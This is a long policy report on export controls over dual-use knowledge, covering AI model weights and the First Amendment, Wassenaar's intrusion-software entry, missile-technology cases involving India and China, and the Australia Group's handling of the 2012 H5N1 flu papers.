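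Legal scholars disagree about how far the older cases apply to AI model weights. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, argued in Lawfare in 2024 that there is no general First Amendment right to distribute weights. He was responding partly to a comment to the Commerce Department organized by the Center for Democracy and Technology and Mozilla and signed by prominent professors of law and computer science. The signers relied on cases that treat source code as speech and warned that courts might find that export controls on published weights implicate the First Amendment and hinder scientific discussion. The Abundance Institute, an advocacy group that favors open models, argued more firmly in its *Public Interest Comment* (2024) that the First Amendment limits the government's power to restrict the publication and use of such models.

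Rozenshtein has the stronger argument about a general right. The source-code cases depend on people reading the code, and most people who download weights want to run them. But the professors claimed only that courts may apply the First Amendment, and they are probably right about some releases, particularly those intended for research. A judge could accept both positions by holding that the First Amendment covers some releases of weights but still lets the government restrict the most dangerous ones.

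The form of the restriction would also matter. If weights are sometimes speech, a rule requiring developers to get permission before posting them is open to the objections that succeeded in Bernstein's case and that the Fifth Circuit dissenter raised about ITAR. A licensing system would be safer in court if it had clear standards, short deadlines and quick judicial review. The government would probably have the advantage while a lawsuit was pending, because the Fifth Circuit's argument that files can't be taken back once published applies strongly to unreleased weights. Once the weights have been online for a few days, a court order would affect the developer much more than the people who already have copies.

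## Hacking software under the Wassenaar Arrangement

In 2013, the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed to control hacking software, but they had difficulty describing it. They defined it by what it does, and the definition covered much of the work of people who fix computer security problems as well as the work of attackers. The American disputes over encryption software and gun files were about whether a government may require a license to publish code. That issue caused little trouble here because the Wassenaar lists already exempted published code.

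### From an agreed list to national law

A group of technical experts prepares changes to the Wassenaar lists for the plenary, a meeting of all members normally held each December. The Wassenaar Arrangement keeps its discussions confidential. Once the members reach consensus, each puts the changes into national law. In the EU, the Commission does this by updating a single list that also includes entries from the other supplier groups. The European Commission's *List of Dual-Use Items Referred to in Article 3 of This Regulation* (2025) is "directly applicable in all Member States", so national parliaments do not have to pass it.

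Each member still decides alone whether to grant a license, so two companies selling the same product to the same foreign ministry could get different decisions from Italy and Germany. A government that favors a sale can approve it without breaking any commitment to the group.

The Wassenaar Arrangement's *List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies and Munitions List* (2022) opens with general notes that limit what it covers. The controls on technology apply only to what is "required" to develop, produce or use a listed item, though they still apply if someone uses that technology for an unlisted product. The software note exempts anything in the public domain, even if it is under copyright, so a hacking tool that its author gives away online is exempt, however dangerous it is. The note also exempts mass-market software, which shops or websites sell to anyone and buyers can install without much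 help. This second exemption does not cover encryption software. Spyware that companies sell only to governments, with training for the users, would not qualify for either exemption.

### Russia's veto

Since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, its membership has made it harder to add items. According to the National Law Review's *EU export control list update* (2026), the European Commission referred in January 2024 to reports that Russia had blocked controls on emerging technologies. Russia has also obstructed the admission of new members, according to a Montenegrin government document quoted in The Geopost's *Russia prevents Montenegro from joining international agreement on arms export control* (2025). Because the meetings are confidential, outsiders cannot easily check which proposals Russia stopped or what reasons it gave.

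The group still agrees on smaller matters. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) lists updated entries on lasers, cameras and parachutes, and the removal of some temperature sensors and underwater lights from the control list. Several changes loosen controls, for example by raising the power at which an industrial laser needs a license. Russia and the other members evidently find it easier to agree to relax a control than to add an important one.

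Other governments have therefore adopted the blocked controls on their own. EU law lets the Commission list only items that the member states have made an international commitment to control. In May 2025 the member states accepted such commitments outside the Wassenaar consensus, and the Commission added a separate "500 series" to the EU list, which included quantum computers and very powerful chips. A second group of additions, which took effect on November 20, 2026, covers more chipmaking equipment and lowers the threshold for some data-center chips to about a quarter of the 2025 figure. The same update narrowed a control on information. Quantum computers stay on the list, but the general entry for computer technology no longer covers the know-how for developing, producing or using them. The know-how for some of their components is still controlled.

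SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, reports that a growing number of states outside the EU have also adopted controls on items that Wassenaar members discussed but could not add. WorldECR (2024), a trade publication, described American and allied interest in a "Wassenaar minus one" that would leave Russia out. These arrangements get around the veto, but they bind fewer countries, and the national lists may differ in wording and timing. That is tolerable for chipmaking machines, which only a few countries can produce, but software is harder to control this way because a company can write it almost anywhere and deliver it by download.

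### What the 2013 entry covered

During the Arab uprisings of 2011, journalists and activists found that repressive governments had European surveillance products. Britain proposed a control on what the members later called intrusion software, and France proposed one on systems that monitor internet traffic. The plenary adopted both in December 2013, when the members could still reach agreement.

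The Wassenaar Arrangement defines intrusion software as software specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus programs, or to defeat a device's protective measures. The software must also either extract or change data on the device, or alter the normal running of a program so that the program carries out instructions from outside. The definition excludes debuggers, reverse-engineering tools and software that owners install to track their own equipment.

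The members controlled the systems and software that people use to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not intrusion software itself. Access Now, a digital rights group, names Hacking Team of Italy and FinFisher, formerly part of Gamma Group, as examples of companies whose products the members had in mind. Such a company sells a police force a console from which officers infect phones and read the data the phones send back. The console needs a license, but the program on the victim's phone does not, because it is intrusion software.

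Leaving intrusion software itself off the control list was sensible. If the list had covered it, a journalist with an infected phone would have exported it whenever she crossed a border, and antivirus companies could not have freely exchanged samples internationally. The list instead covers the console used to operate the software, which stays with the vendor and its customer, who know what they are trading.

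The control on technology made much of this care ineffective. A person could send finished intrusion software abroad without a license but might need one to send an explanation of how to write it.

### A bug report as an export

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (May 20, 2015) proposed how the United States would apply the entry. Exporters would need a license for every country except Canada. The controls would cover commercial penetration-testing products, which companies use to attack their own networks in search of weaknesses, and proprietary research on how to exploit vulnerabilities. The bureau also proposed to withhold the usual mass-market exemption.

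Suppose a researcher in Ohio finds a flaw in a router made in Taiwan. Under this proposal, she could probably email the manufacturer a plain description, because the bureau had said that information about a vulnerability and its causes would not be controlled. But manufacturers often want proof that a flaw is serious, so she writes a short program that gets past the router's protections and makes the router run her commands. The program would be intrusion software, and her notes on how she built it would be technology for developing intrusion software. She would need a license to send those notes to the manufacturer, even though no other company can fix the router.

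A researcher who found a flaw and applied for an export license to share it might not get one. The US Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a presumption against licensing items with "zero-day exploit capabilities", meaning the ability to exploit flaws that the manufacturer does not yet know about. Every new flaw fits that description until someone reports it. The researcher could avoid the license by publishing her notes, but then criminals could read them before the manufacturer fixed the flaw. She would also lose any reward, according to RCE Security, a security researcher's website, because companies pay for bug reports only if they receive them before the public does.

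Large companies faced the same problem internally. Martin and Willis (2015), an export lawyer and a security manager at Google, wrote that the company might need thousands or even tens of thousands of licenses. The rule could apply to its emails, bug-tracking systems and instant messages, and even to conversations between engineers in the same room. Google had an obvious interest in avoiding this burden, but its concern about foreign bug reports had a real basis, since it had paid more than $4 million to outside researchers in many countries for finding flaws. Licensing was also a problem outside the United States. In September 2015 HP withdrew from running a phone-hacking contest in Tokyo because of the difficulty of getting licenses in Wassenaar countries.

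### The repair

The Bureau of Industry and Security had admitted in its proposal that it did not know how the rule would affect businesses, and had asked whether the rule would harm legitimate research. It received almost 300 comments. Some critics of the proposal still wanted controls on spyware. Privacy International's *US Publishes Proposed Rules Implementing 2013 Wassenaar Agreements* (2015), for example, objected that the proposal lacked strong and clear protections for security research.

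Because the problem lay partly in the international text, which other members were already applying, the US government went back to Wassenaar in 2016 and 2017 to renegotiate it instead of just rewriting its own rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information Security Controls* (2021) describes three changes that the members published in December 2017. They substituted "command and control", which better describes how an attacker controls infected devices, for the broad references to operating and communicating with intrusion software. They also exempted software that only delivers ordinary updates with the owner's permission, and technology exchanged for vulnerability disclosure or cyber incident response.

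The exemption for vulnerability disclosure covers reporting a flaw to, or analyzing it with, the people responsible for fixing it or coordinating the repair. A researcher in Ohio can now send her notes on a flaw to the people in Taiwan who are responsible for fixing it. The exemption would not cover her if she sold the notes to a broker who resells flaws to intelligence agencies, or sent them to a friend abroad who collects flaws. Under a second note, governments may still check whether people who claim the exemption qualify.

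The United States published its rule on October 21, 2021, nearly eight years after the original agreement, and the rule took effect early in 2022. It added a license exception called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports, which lets companies send the controlled items to most countries without applying for a license. The exception does not cover embargoed countries, or many government customers in a longer list of countries that raise security concerns. In some of these, including China and Russia, it also excludes most private customers, though banks, insurers and hospitals can still qualify. Exporters may not use the exception if they know, or have reason to know, that the buyer will break into a system without its owner's permission.

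The bureau expected the new hacking entries to produce about 50 license applications a year and the whole rule to cost $2,520 in paperwork. Six years earlier, Google alone had expected to need thousands of licenses. The bureau had no data on exports of hacking tools, so it estimated its figure from general trade statistics. Still, the gap is so large that the revision must have removed most of the burden on researchers.

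### Effects on the spyware trade

It is harder to show that the controls reduced sales of spyware. Companies and their customers keep such sales secret, and there is no reliable count from before 2013 to compare with later years. The best evidence comes from a few companies.

The EU added the new entries to its control list at the end of 2014, so Hacking Team needed permission from the Italian government to sell outside the EU. Italy gave it a global license, which let it supply many countries without separate approvals. In July 2015 an intruder published about 400 gigabytes of the company's files. They showed sales to repressive governments, including Sudan and Ethiopia, though some of these sales were made before the control existed. In 2016 Italy withdrew the global license, and the company had to apply for each sale outside the EU. The control gave Italy legal power to restrain Hacking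 Team, but Italy used it only after the public had seen the customer list. The company later changed owners and became Memento Labs, which was still selling spyware in 2025.

In 2023, Munich prosecutors charged four former managers of the German company FinFisher with selling surveillance software to Turkey without the license that export controls required. The company had already filed for insolvency.

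A license requirement restricts sales much less when the government favors them. Israel is not a Wassenaar member but requires licenses for spyware, and its defense ministry approved sales of NSO Group's Pegasus to governments that used it against journalists and dissidents.

The EU's 2021 dual-use regulation tries to give human rights more weight in export licensing. An exporter needs a license even for an unlisted surveillance product once the authorities warn that the buyer may use it for internal repression or serious violations of human rights. An exporter that discovers such a risk itself must tell the authorities. A Council of the European Union document on applying the regulation discusses facial recognition and location tracking as well as intrusion software, so the rule covers much more than the 2013 entry. But national governments still make the licensing decisions. Greece acknowledged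 in 2022 that it had licensed sales of the spyware Predator to Madagascar.

### Defining software by function

Critics of the 2013 control argued that it was misconceived because attackers and defenders use the same techniques. A program that tests whether a bank's computers can resist an intruder has to do what an intruder does, so no description of its technical behavior will distinguish it from an intruder's program. Supporters of the revised text can reply that researchers now report flaws without licenses, while spyware companies still need them.

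Both are partly right. The critics have a very strong argument against the definition, which the renegotiation left largely unchanged. The 2017 exemptions and the American license exception depend on other criteria, such as who receives the information and what they will do with it. These criteria are better, but officials can't apply them by examining the software. They have to rely on what exporters know about their customers and are willing to admit.

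A functional definition can work when the function is unusual. France's 2013 proposal covered systems that monitor a national-scale internet network. A system falls under it only if it analyzes, extracts and indexes the content of the traffic, and was specially designed to search by personal details and map a person's contacts. Systems for marketing or for measuring network quality are exempt. The Bureau of Industry and Security received far fewer comments on this entry than on the one for intrusion software, probably because hardly anyone needs to map a population's contacts to protect a network.

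The intrusion entry also depends on the words "specially designed". It covers software specially designed to generate intrusion software, so an AI model that a company trained for that purpose could well need a license. A general-purpose model would probably not be covered, even if it were better at hacking, because its developer designed it to do many things. But if it explained to a user abroad how to build a new piece of intrusion software, the explanation might be controlled technology even though the model was not, unless the information was already public or the user was responsible for fixing the flaw.

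## Missile know-how and software: rocket engines for India and failure reports for China

The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) has had less trouble with definitions than Wassenaar's members had with intrusion software, because few people need a large rocket and its range and payload can be measured. Knowledge of how to build rockets is harder to control than the rockets themselves, since engineers use it for satellites as well as warheads and often pass it on as advice. In the 1990s the United States pressed Russia to keep such knowledge from India, and it later penalized two American companies for giving advice to China.

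### How the list is built

The MTCR's *Equipment, Software and Technology Annex* (2024) divides its items into two categories. Category I contains complete rockets (including space launchers) and drones that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometers, along with their main subsystems, such as rocket stages, large engines and accurate guidance sets. Category II contains everything else on the list, including propellants, wind tunnels, and rockets that can travel 300 kilometers with a smaller payload. Because a rocket flies farther with a lighter load, officials also have to consider how far it could fly with a payload other than the advertised one.

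Each entry has the same five headings: equipment, test and production equipment, materials, software, and technology. The entry for complete rockets also covers factories specially designed to make them, software that coordinates a rocket's subsystems, and the information needed to develop, produce or use any of these. Certain computers for simulating missiles need a license only if the seller includes listed missile-design software.

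Like Wassenaar's list, the missile list exempts published information, mass-market software and basic scientific research. The MTCR defines basic research as work done mainly to learn fundamental principles rather than to reach a specific practical goal. A general study of how hot gases flow would probably be exempt, but a study of the flow in a particular rocket nozzle probably would not.

The MTCR guidelines set "a strong presumption to deny" export licenses for Category I items, whatever the buyer's purpose. Governments are not to approve any exports of Category I factories. They may approve other Category I exports only on rare occasions, after the buyer's government has made binding promises about how it will use the item and about not passing it on. Governments are also supposed to scrutinize design and production technology as closely as the equipment, but only "to the extent permitted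 by national legislation". A government whose laws don't cover advice given in a meeting can therefore follow the guidelines without controlling such advice.

Each government decides for itself how to apply the presumption, and the United States has loosened its interpretation. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, it began treating some Category I drones with top speeds below 800 kilometers per hour as Category II in July 2020, partly to sell more of them. *Revising Missile Controls Is Necessary To Help Allies* (2025), by Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm that favors more exports, describes a memorandum President Biden issued in January 2025 to ease missile exports to allies. More changes may follow, since ExecutiveGov reports that the State Department official who ran the 2026 overhaul of ITAR will take up missile export policy next.

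The list has changed very little. The only revision marked in the edition of March 14, 2024 is to an entry on a type of steel. The *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025) says the EU used that edition for its own list in November 2025. The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* reports that the EU's next update drew on new decisions by the three other supplier groups. It mentions none by the missile regime, so the 2024 text is probably still current.

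### Written information and working knowledge

The MTCR list counts "skills" and "working knowledge" as technical assistance, so it covers tacit knowledge as well as blueprints and manuals. A drawing can specify where a weld goes and how strong it must be, but a welder learns to make it by practicing. Similarly, an experienced engineer may look at the data from a failed test and suspect a particular part because she has seen something similar before. She could write down her conclusion, but would have trouble explaining in writing how to diagnose other failures.

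This difference affects enforcement because a government can seize a blueprint but can't take back a skill that someone has already learned. Skills spread slowly, though, since the learner usually needs months or years with a teacher. A government that stops the teacher from going abroad can therefore cause a significant delay, at least until the learners acquire the skill through trial and error.

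The list also treats knowing how to use a product differently from knowing how to make it. A license to export a listed item automatically covers the minimum technology needed to install, operate, maintain and repair it, as well as software that fixes defects without otherwise improving the item. It doesn't cover the technology for making the item. The dispute over India's rocket engines ended with much the same arrangement.

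### Cryogenic engines for India

In January 1991 Glavkosmos, the Soviet (later Russian) space agency, signed a contract with the Indian Space Research Organisation (ISRO). According to Iran Watch, Glavkosmos agreed to supply two cryogenic rocket stages and transfer the technology behind them. A cryogenic engine burns extremely cold liquid hydrogen and oxygen, which give more thrust for their weight than other common propellants. India wanted the engines for a new launcher, the GSLV, that would put heavy communications satellites into high orbits.

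The United States considered the deal a breach of the missile regime's guidelines. It sanctioned Glavkosmos and ISRO on May 6, 1992, and announced the sanctions five days later in a State Department statement, *U.S. Sanctions Imposed on Russian, Indian Space Groups* (1992), archived by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). For two years, neither organization could receive licensed American exports, sell goods to the United States or win US government contracts. Neither Russia nor India belonged to the regime, but American law required sanctions on both supplier and buyer when one outsider helped another build missiles. The department added that the United States might waive the penalties if the two sides ended the deal.

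The regime's guidelines are not supposed to impede national space programs, as long as those programs could not contribute to delivering weapons of mass destruction. Few space launcher programs can meet this condition, because the MTCR describes the technology in a launcher as "virtually identical" to that in a ballistic missile. That similarity justifies caution in general, but it was a weak argument against this engine. Liquid hydrogen boils away unless kept extremely cold, so an army can't keep a missile fueled with it and ready to fire. No country has deployed a ballistic missile with such an engine. India built its long-range Agni missiles with solid fuel and in 2012 tested one that could fly 5,000 kilometers, nearly two years before its own cryogenic engine first worked in flight.

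Supporters of the sanctions could reply that the list classifies large engines by their total thrust over a full burn, whatever fuel they use, and that an exception for one engine would have started an argument over every later sale. Some skills, such as making light tanks and reliable pumps, also carry over from launchers to missiles. Still, the sanctions probably did more to uphold the rule than to slow India's missile program.

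Russia gave way because it wanted other things from Washington. In June 1993, while the two countries were still negotiating, a State Department spokesman said in a briefing archived by FAS that Prime Minister Viktor Chernomyrdin's postponed visit to the United States was "very directly connected" to the outcome. Russia agreed in September to follow the regime's guidelines, and the two governments signed an agreement that let Russian rockets launch a limited number of Western commercial satellites. In October, Glavkosmos halted the technology transfer to India. The Wisconsin Project, which compiled press reports on Russian exports, describes a renegotiated contract for up to nine engines instead of the original two. Without the technology transfer, India would have to work out for itself how to make more.

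India took a little over twenty years to develop a working cryogenic engine of its own. Its GSLV rocket first flew in April 2001 with a Russian engine. The Indian engine failed on its first flight in April 2010 and succeeded on its second, on January 5, 2014.

The refusal caused only part of that delay, because India would have needed years to learn the technology even with Russian teachers. The Viking rocket engine offers a rough comparison. France agreed to share its technology in 1974, and Indian engineers went there to work on it. The first Indian-built version ran on a test stand in 1985, eleven years later. At the same pace from January 1991, India would have tested its own cryogenic engine in about 2002 and might have flown it by 2004. By this estimate, the refusal delayed India by about ten years.

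The true figure could easily be five years or fifteen. A cryogenic engine is harder to build than the Viking, so Russian help might have taken longer to produce results, but Indian engineers had much more experience in the 1990s than in the 1970s and might have learned faster. India's satellites were delayed less than its engine industry, because the Russian engines let the GSLV fly from 2001.

India's engineers also had finished Russian engines to study, and the engine they eventually flew closely resembles them. They still could not build one quickly because they had to learn how to make and test the parts, and they lost a rocket in 2010 while doing so. This is fairly good evidence that withholding tacit knowledge can slow a capable country for years, even one that owns the finished product, but it gives little reason to think that withholding can stop such a country altogether.

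India joined the missile regime in 2016. The United States sanctioned Glavkosmos again in July 1998 over what it considered help for Iran's missile programs, and lifted those sanctions in March 2010. If the accusation was correct, pressure over the Indian contract had not changed how Glavkosmos treated other customers.

### Advice after failed Chinese launches

Chinese rockets carrying American-made satellites failed in 1992, 1995 and 1996. Hughes Space and Communications built the first two satellites, for Australian and Asian customers, according to the U.S. House Select Committee's *Satellite Launches in the PRC*. Space Systems/Loral built the third, Intelsat 708. The new Long March 3B rocket carrying it crashed on February 15, 1996, killing people in a village near the launch site.

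Insurers wanted to know what had gone wrong before they would cover more launches, so the satellite makers helped investigate. After the 1996 crash, an Independent Review Committee checked the Chinese investigation. The committee included four senior engineers from Loral, two from Hughes, one from Germany's Daimler-Benz Aerospace, and several retired experts from other organizations. They met Chinese engineers in Palo Alto and Beijing.

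The Chinese engineers showed the reviewers the design of the rocket's guidance unit and explained what they thought had failed. The reviewers replied that this explanation did not account for the rocket's flight data. In May 1996 the reviewers' preliminary report went to China Great Wall Industry Corporation, the state company that sold the launches. The Chinese later blamed a different part of the guidance unit. According to the U.S. House Select Committee (1999), the Defense Department concluded that the review very likely led the Chinese to the true fault.

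The review involved no transfer of hardware, and the Chinese supplied most of the design information. The Americans and their colleagues mainly contributed judgment. They had seen enough failures to recognize that an explanation was wrong, and saying so gave the Chinese a reason to keep looking. The government had helped readers of *The Progressive* in a similar way in 1979, when its affidavits confirmed that Howard Morland's guesses were essentially right.

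The House committee, known as the Cox Committee after its chairman, Christopher Cox, investigated these episodes along with Chinese nuclear spying. The Congressional Research Service's *China's Technology Acquisitions* summarizes its findings. The committee concluded that Hughes and Loral had transferred missile design information and know-how without the State Department licenses that ITAR required. It also said the information had made Chinese satellite rockets more reliable and would be useful for designing future ballistic missiles.

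The companies disputed the seriousness of what they had done. In a disclosure to the State Department, Loral said its staff had acted "in good faith" and that harm to American interests "appears to have been minimal". The Cox Committee put "voluntary" in quotation marks when it described this disclosure and a similar one from Hughes, because the department had insisted on both. But the companies also said they had never tried to hide their help. The *Los Angeles Times* article *The System Takes Heat for Possible Transfer of Secrets* notes that the government began examining Loral's review in 1996 after a Defense Department analyst read about it in the trade paper *Space News*. That openness supports Loral's claim of good faith, though Loral could still have misjudged the value of its advice.

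In its published reply to the Cox Report (archived by FAS, 1999), China discussed a routine calculation of how a rocket and its satellite will shake together during launch. The satellite's maker supplies a simplified mathematical model for this calculation, and China argued that nobody could reconstruct the satellite from the model. That may be true, but it shows only that the satellite's secrets were safe, and the Cox Committee was also worried about what the Chinese had learned about their own rockets.

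Those rockets did improve. Congressional Research Service's *China*, a chronology of the affair, records that after the three failures China reported 28 successful launches in a row. If one launch in ten had still been failing, the chance of such a run would have been about one in twenty. But the figures don't show how much of the improvement came from the Western review and how much from China's own repairs and quality checks, or that any Chinese missile became more reliable. At least three classified studies reportedly found harm to national security, but the public can't examine their reasoning.

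Loral agreed to a $20 million civil settlement in 2002. Hughes and Boeing, which had bought Hughes's satellite business, agreed to a $32 million penalty in early 2003. The settlements came six or more years after the review, and no jury decided whether the companies had broken the law. John L. Martin, who had led national security prosecutions at the Justice Department, told the Los Angeles Times that cases about technical data are much harder than cases about a device. "You literally have to catch them red-handed", he said. Hughes also had an export license for some of its work, so a prosecutor would have had to show that it knowingly exceeded the license.

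Consulting is especially hard to police this way. An engineer who has permission to answer a customer's questions can exceed that permission in a single remark, and there may be no record of it. The reviewers left a written report, which made their case easier to investigate than most.

Congress responded by moving licensing authority over commercial satellites from the Commerce Department back to the State Department, effective March 15, 1999, according to the Congressional Research Service. American manufacturers complained for years that the stricter rules drove away foreign customers. A law signed in January 2013 let the president return most commercial satellites to the Commerce Department's rules but kept the ban on exporting them to China.

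### Stolen projectile software

American penalties could hurt Glavkosmos, Loral and Hughes, but the hackers who stole software from Arrow Tech Associates, a small engineering company in Vermont, had little reason to care about its export license.

Arrow Tech sold PRODAS, a program that helps engineers design projectiles, from bullets to guided artillery shells. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, PRODAS was on the U.S. Munitions List, so exporting it required a State Department license. The missile regime's entry for design software might not have covered it, because that entry is limited to software "specially designed" for large missiles and drones and their main subsystems, and the regime interprets that phrase to exclude anything with another use.

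Arrow Tech also protected its software with a hardware key. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Two Iranians Charged with Hacking US Defense Technology Maker*, customers downloaded a locked copy from the company's website and opened it with a code from the key. They typically paid between $40,000 and $800,000. This was a sensible way to control software because the company could distribute the file and protect the key. ITAR's later exception for encrypted data works in much the same way.

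US prosecutors allege that the protection failed. In an indictment unsealed in July 2017, they accused Mohammed Saeed Ajily of recruiting Mohammed Reza Rezakhah to break into companies' computers and steal software for resale. CyberScoop dates the wider hacking campaign from 2007 to 2013, and the Justice Department says that Rezakhah hacked Arrow Tech in October 2012. Ajily then allegedly offered PRODAS to Iranian customers, including universities, the military and other government bodies. His marketing mentioned that such sales broke American export controls and sanctions. The license requirement was apparently a selling point, because it showed buyers that they could not easily get the software elsewhere.

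The charges included exporting defense articles without a license, as Federal Times reports, as well as computer crimes and wire fraud. The export charge could lengthen a sentence, but it could hardly have prevented the theft, because someone willing to break into a company's network would not ask the State Department for a license. The license rule worked on Arrow Tech because it had a business to protect and could refuse an Iranian order. Only the company's security could have stopped the thieves from taking the program out of Vermont.

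A design program also contains some of its developers' experience, because it lets another engineer use years of their measurements and calculations without repeating the work. Software can therefore spread some expertise much faster than a teacher can. The user still has to choose sensible inputs, recognize a bad result and test real projectiles, so PRODAS would have been most useful to people who already knew the field. The universities and military bodies on Ajily's alleged customer list presumably employed such people. Public accounts of the case do not show whether any of them designed a better weapon with PRODAS.

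Only one of the three accused men is known to have faced an American court. According to VOA, he was arrested in 2013 and pleaded guilty, and the United States returned him to Iran in a 2016 prisoner swap. A US court issued arrest warrants for Ajily and Rezakhah, but American police cannot arrest them while they stay in Iran, and an arrest would not recover the copies their customers already have.

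## Pathogen research and the Australia Group: the H5N1 flu papers

Unlike missile engineers, biologists build careers on publishing what they find. In 2012 the Dutch government required the virologist Ron Fouchier to get an export license before sending a paper on bird flu to the American journal *Science*. No European government had previously required an export permit for a journal manuscript. The license requirement stemmed from the Australia Group, whose members coordinate export controls on chemical and biological weapons.

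### The group and its lists

A UN investigation into chemical attacks during the Iran–Iraq war of the 1980s found that some of the ingredients and equipment used to make the weapons had come from Western countries. In response, fifteen states formed the Australia Group in 1985, and the group added biological weapons to its work in 1991. It has five common control lists, which cover chemical weapons ingredients, chemical manufacturing equipment, biological equipment, human and animal pathogens, and plant pathogens (Brockmann, *The Australia Group at 40*, 2025).

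The group decides by consensus, like Wassenaar and the missile regime, but unlike them it does not include Russia. Brockmann finds that it has agreed on changes to its lists more consistently than any other supplier group. Members can adopt a change between meetings if nobody objects by a deadline. But he also notes that the group has had no major reform in ten years, and only Mexico and India have joined since 2007. Albania and Montenegro promised in 2025 to follow its rules without becoming members.

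The Australia Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Sensitive Chemical or Biological Items* (2015) tell governments to refuse a transfer if they judge that the buyer intends the item for a weapons program or terrorism, or that there is a significant risk of diversion. This is milder than the missile regime's strong presumption against exporting large rockets, and reasonably so, because vaccine factories use much of the same equipment as weapons programs. A member that wants to approve a sale must first consult any other member that has refused an essentially identical one. The guidelines define such a sale by the chemical, agent or equipment and by the buyer, which works for a fermentation tank but not for a journal article available to everyone.

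The controls on information in the Australia Group's *Control List of Dual-Use Biological Equipment and Related Technology and Software* (2025) cover technology "directly associated with" a listed pathogen or piece of equipment, whether someone shares it by email, over the telephone or through training. They apply only as far as each country's law permits, and they exempt information in the public domain, basic scientific research, and the minimum information needed for a patent application.

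The Australia Group defines basic research much as the missile regime does, as work that mainly seeks new knowledge rather than a practical result. The exemption for basic research therefore depends on the scientists' purpose, not on how dangerous the result is. A researcher who made a pathogen more dangerous out of curiosity would have a stronger claim to the exemption than one who did the same thing while trying to develop a vaccine.

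### Software for making DNA

The Australia Group controls only the software specified in its lists, and its biological equipment list has one software entry. The entry covers software designed for listed nucleic acid synthesizers, which are machines that make DNA or similar molecules to order. The software must also be "capable of designing and building functional genetic elements from digital sequence data".

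The United States proposed this control in November 2020. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), acting under a 2018 law on emerging technologies, had concluded that the software could help someone produce a pathogen or toxin without first obtaining a controlled organism or its genetic material. BIS says that the Australia Group finalized its decision on August 6, 2021. The American rule took effect on October 5 (Federal Register, 2021), eleven months after it was proposed. The American rule on hacking software took nearly seven years to go through the same process. The software control for pathogens and toxins affected far fewer people, and BIS received only four sets of comments on it. Exporters generally do not need a license to send the software to other Australia Group members.

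One commenter thought "capable of" was too broad, because an exporter might not know everything that a program could do. The bureau replied in the Federal Register that limiting the rule to software designed for making pathogens and toxins would have left out too much. This seems right, since hardly anyone would advertise a program for that purpose. The Wassenaar entry on hacking tools depends heavily on what the developer designed the software to do. The synthesizer entry combines tests of design and capability. The software must be designed for a listed machine, but nobody has to show that its developer intended it for weapons.

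The software entry refers to the Australia Group's list of machines, so its reach also changes when that list does. An earlier version of the list covered synthesizers that could make strands longer than 1,500 bases, the units of genetic code, with an error rate below a set limit. The October 2025 version lowered the length to 500 bases and dropped the error limit, which brought more software under control without changing the software entry's wording.

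The synthesizer entry would probably not cover most biological design tools, which are AI models that propose new proteins or genetic sequences. Even a highly capable tool would fail the first test unless its developer designed it to work with a listed synthesizer. A tool that anyone could freely download and share would also be in the public domain. Its output might still count as technology if it contained unpublished information about producing a listed pathogen.

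The Australia Group has said very little in public about biological design tools. Its chair's 2025 statement reports that participants discussed artificial intelligence and "noted both its benefits and risks". The June 2026 statement repeats that sentence word for word, and neither statement mentions the tools. Members may have gone further in their deliberations, which are confidential. The Strategist's *As AI worsens WMD threat, Australia must lead response* urged them to make the subject a priority. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) notes that AI already helps researchers design drugs, and that some researchers think people could misuse it to produce dangerous biological and chemical compounds.

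### Two flu papers and a request for cuts

H5N1 is a bird flu virus that rarely infects people, but by 2011 it had killed about 60 percent of those known to have caught it. People caught it from birds, and it did not spread easily between people. In September 2011 Fouchier, of the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, told a conference in Malta that his team had produced a version that could spread through the air between ferrets. Flu researchers use ferrets as stand-ins for humans, so the announcement suggested that the virus might cause a human pandemic.

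Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science*, and a group led by Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who worked in the United States, submitted a similar one to *Nature*. In December the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel that advises the US government, recommended that the papers be published only if certain crucial details were removed, because it feared that terrorists or a rogue scientist might use them. The advice was not legally binding, but both journals held back the papers while the argument continued.

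The American plan was to publish the main conclusions and give the withheld details only to scientists and health officials with a good reason to see them. This compromise was attractive in principle because a laboratory watching for dangerous changes in bird flu might need the full results, while most readers needed to know only that the virus could change in this way.

But there was no lawful channel for sharing the details like this. For government-funded research, American policy since 1985 had relied on classification to protect sensitive results. Classification would have limited the details to people with security clearances, excluding most foreign virologists, including those in countries where H5N1 was infecting people. If the details had stayed unclassified but unpublished, the exemption for published information would not have applied. Because they were technical information about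 a listed virus, sending them to a laboratory in Egypt or Vietnam might then have required a separate export license. A US agency that kept copies might also have had to release them under freedom of information law.

Limiting the full papers to approved readers would have required someone to decide who qualified, and any approved reader could have passed the text on. Participants at a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 concluded that nobody could set up a suitable system quickly, and they favored publishing both papers in full after a delay.

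In March the American board reversed its recommendation. CIDRAP News' *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings* (2013) reports that the board had examined the findings in more detail and received further information and clarifications from the scientists. This may well have changed some members' view of the danger. But there was no way to share the details selectively, so in practice the board had to choose between full publication and withholding the results even from people who could have used them to protect the public. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May.

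### The Dutch license

Fouchier still needed permission from the Dutch government. According to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015), many officials wanted to block publication but had no direct legal power to do so. They turned to the EU's 2009 dual-use regulation, which drew on the Australia Group's lists and covered highly pathogenic bird flu viruses and related technical data.

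The Dutch government had entered the dispute late. The US National Institutes of Health had agreed to fund the project years earlier, and the Rotterdam laboratory had upgraded its safety arrangements for it. Fouchier had sat on the advisory board for the Dutch code of conduct on biosecurity, and he used the code when he began the work. The code was meant to make scientists think about misuse, but it contained no rulings on particular experiments. On March 8, 2012, a speaker in a debate in the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, complained that nobody had assessed in advance whether such research was desirable at all.

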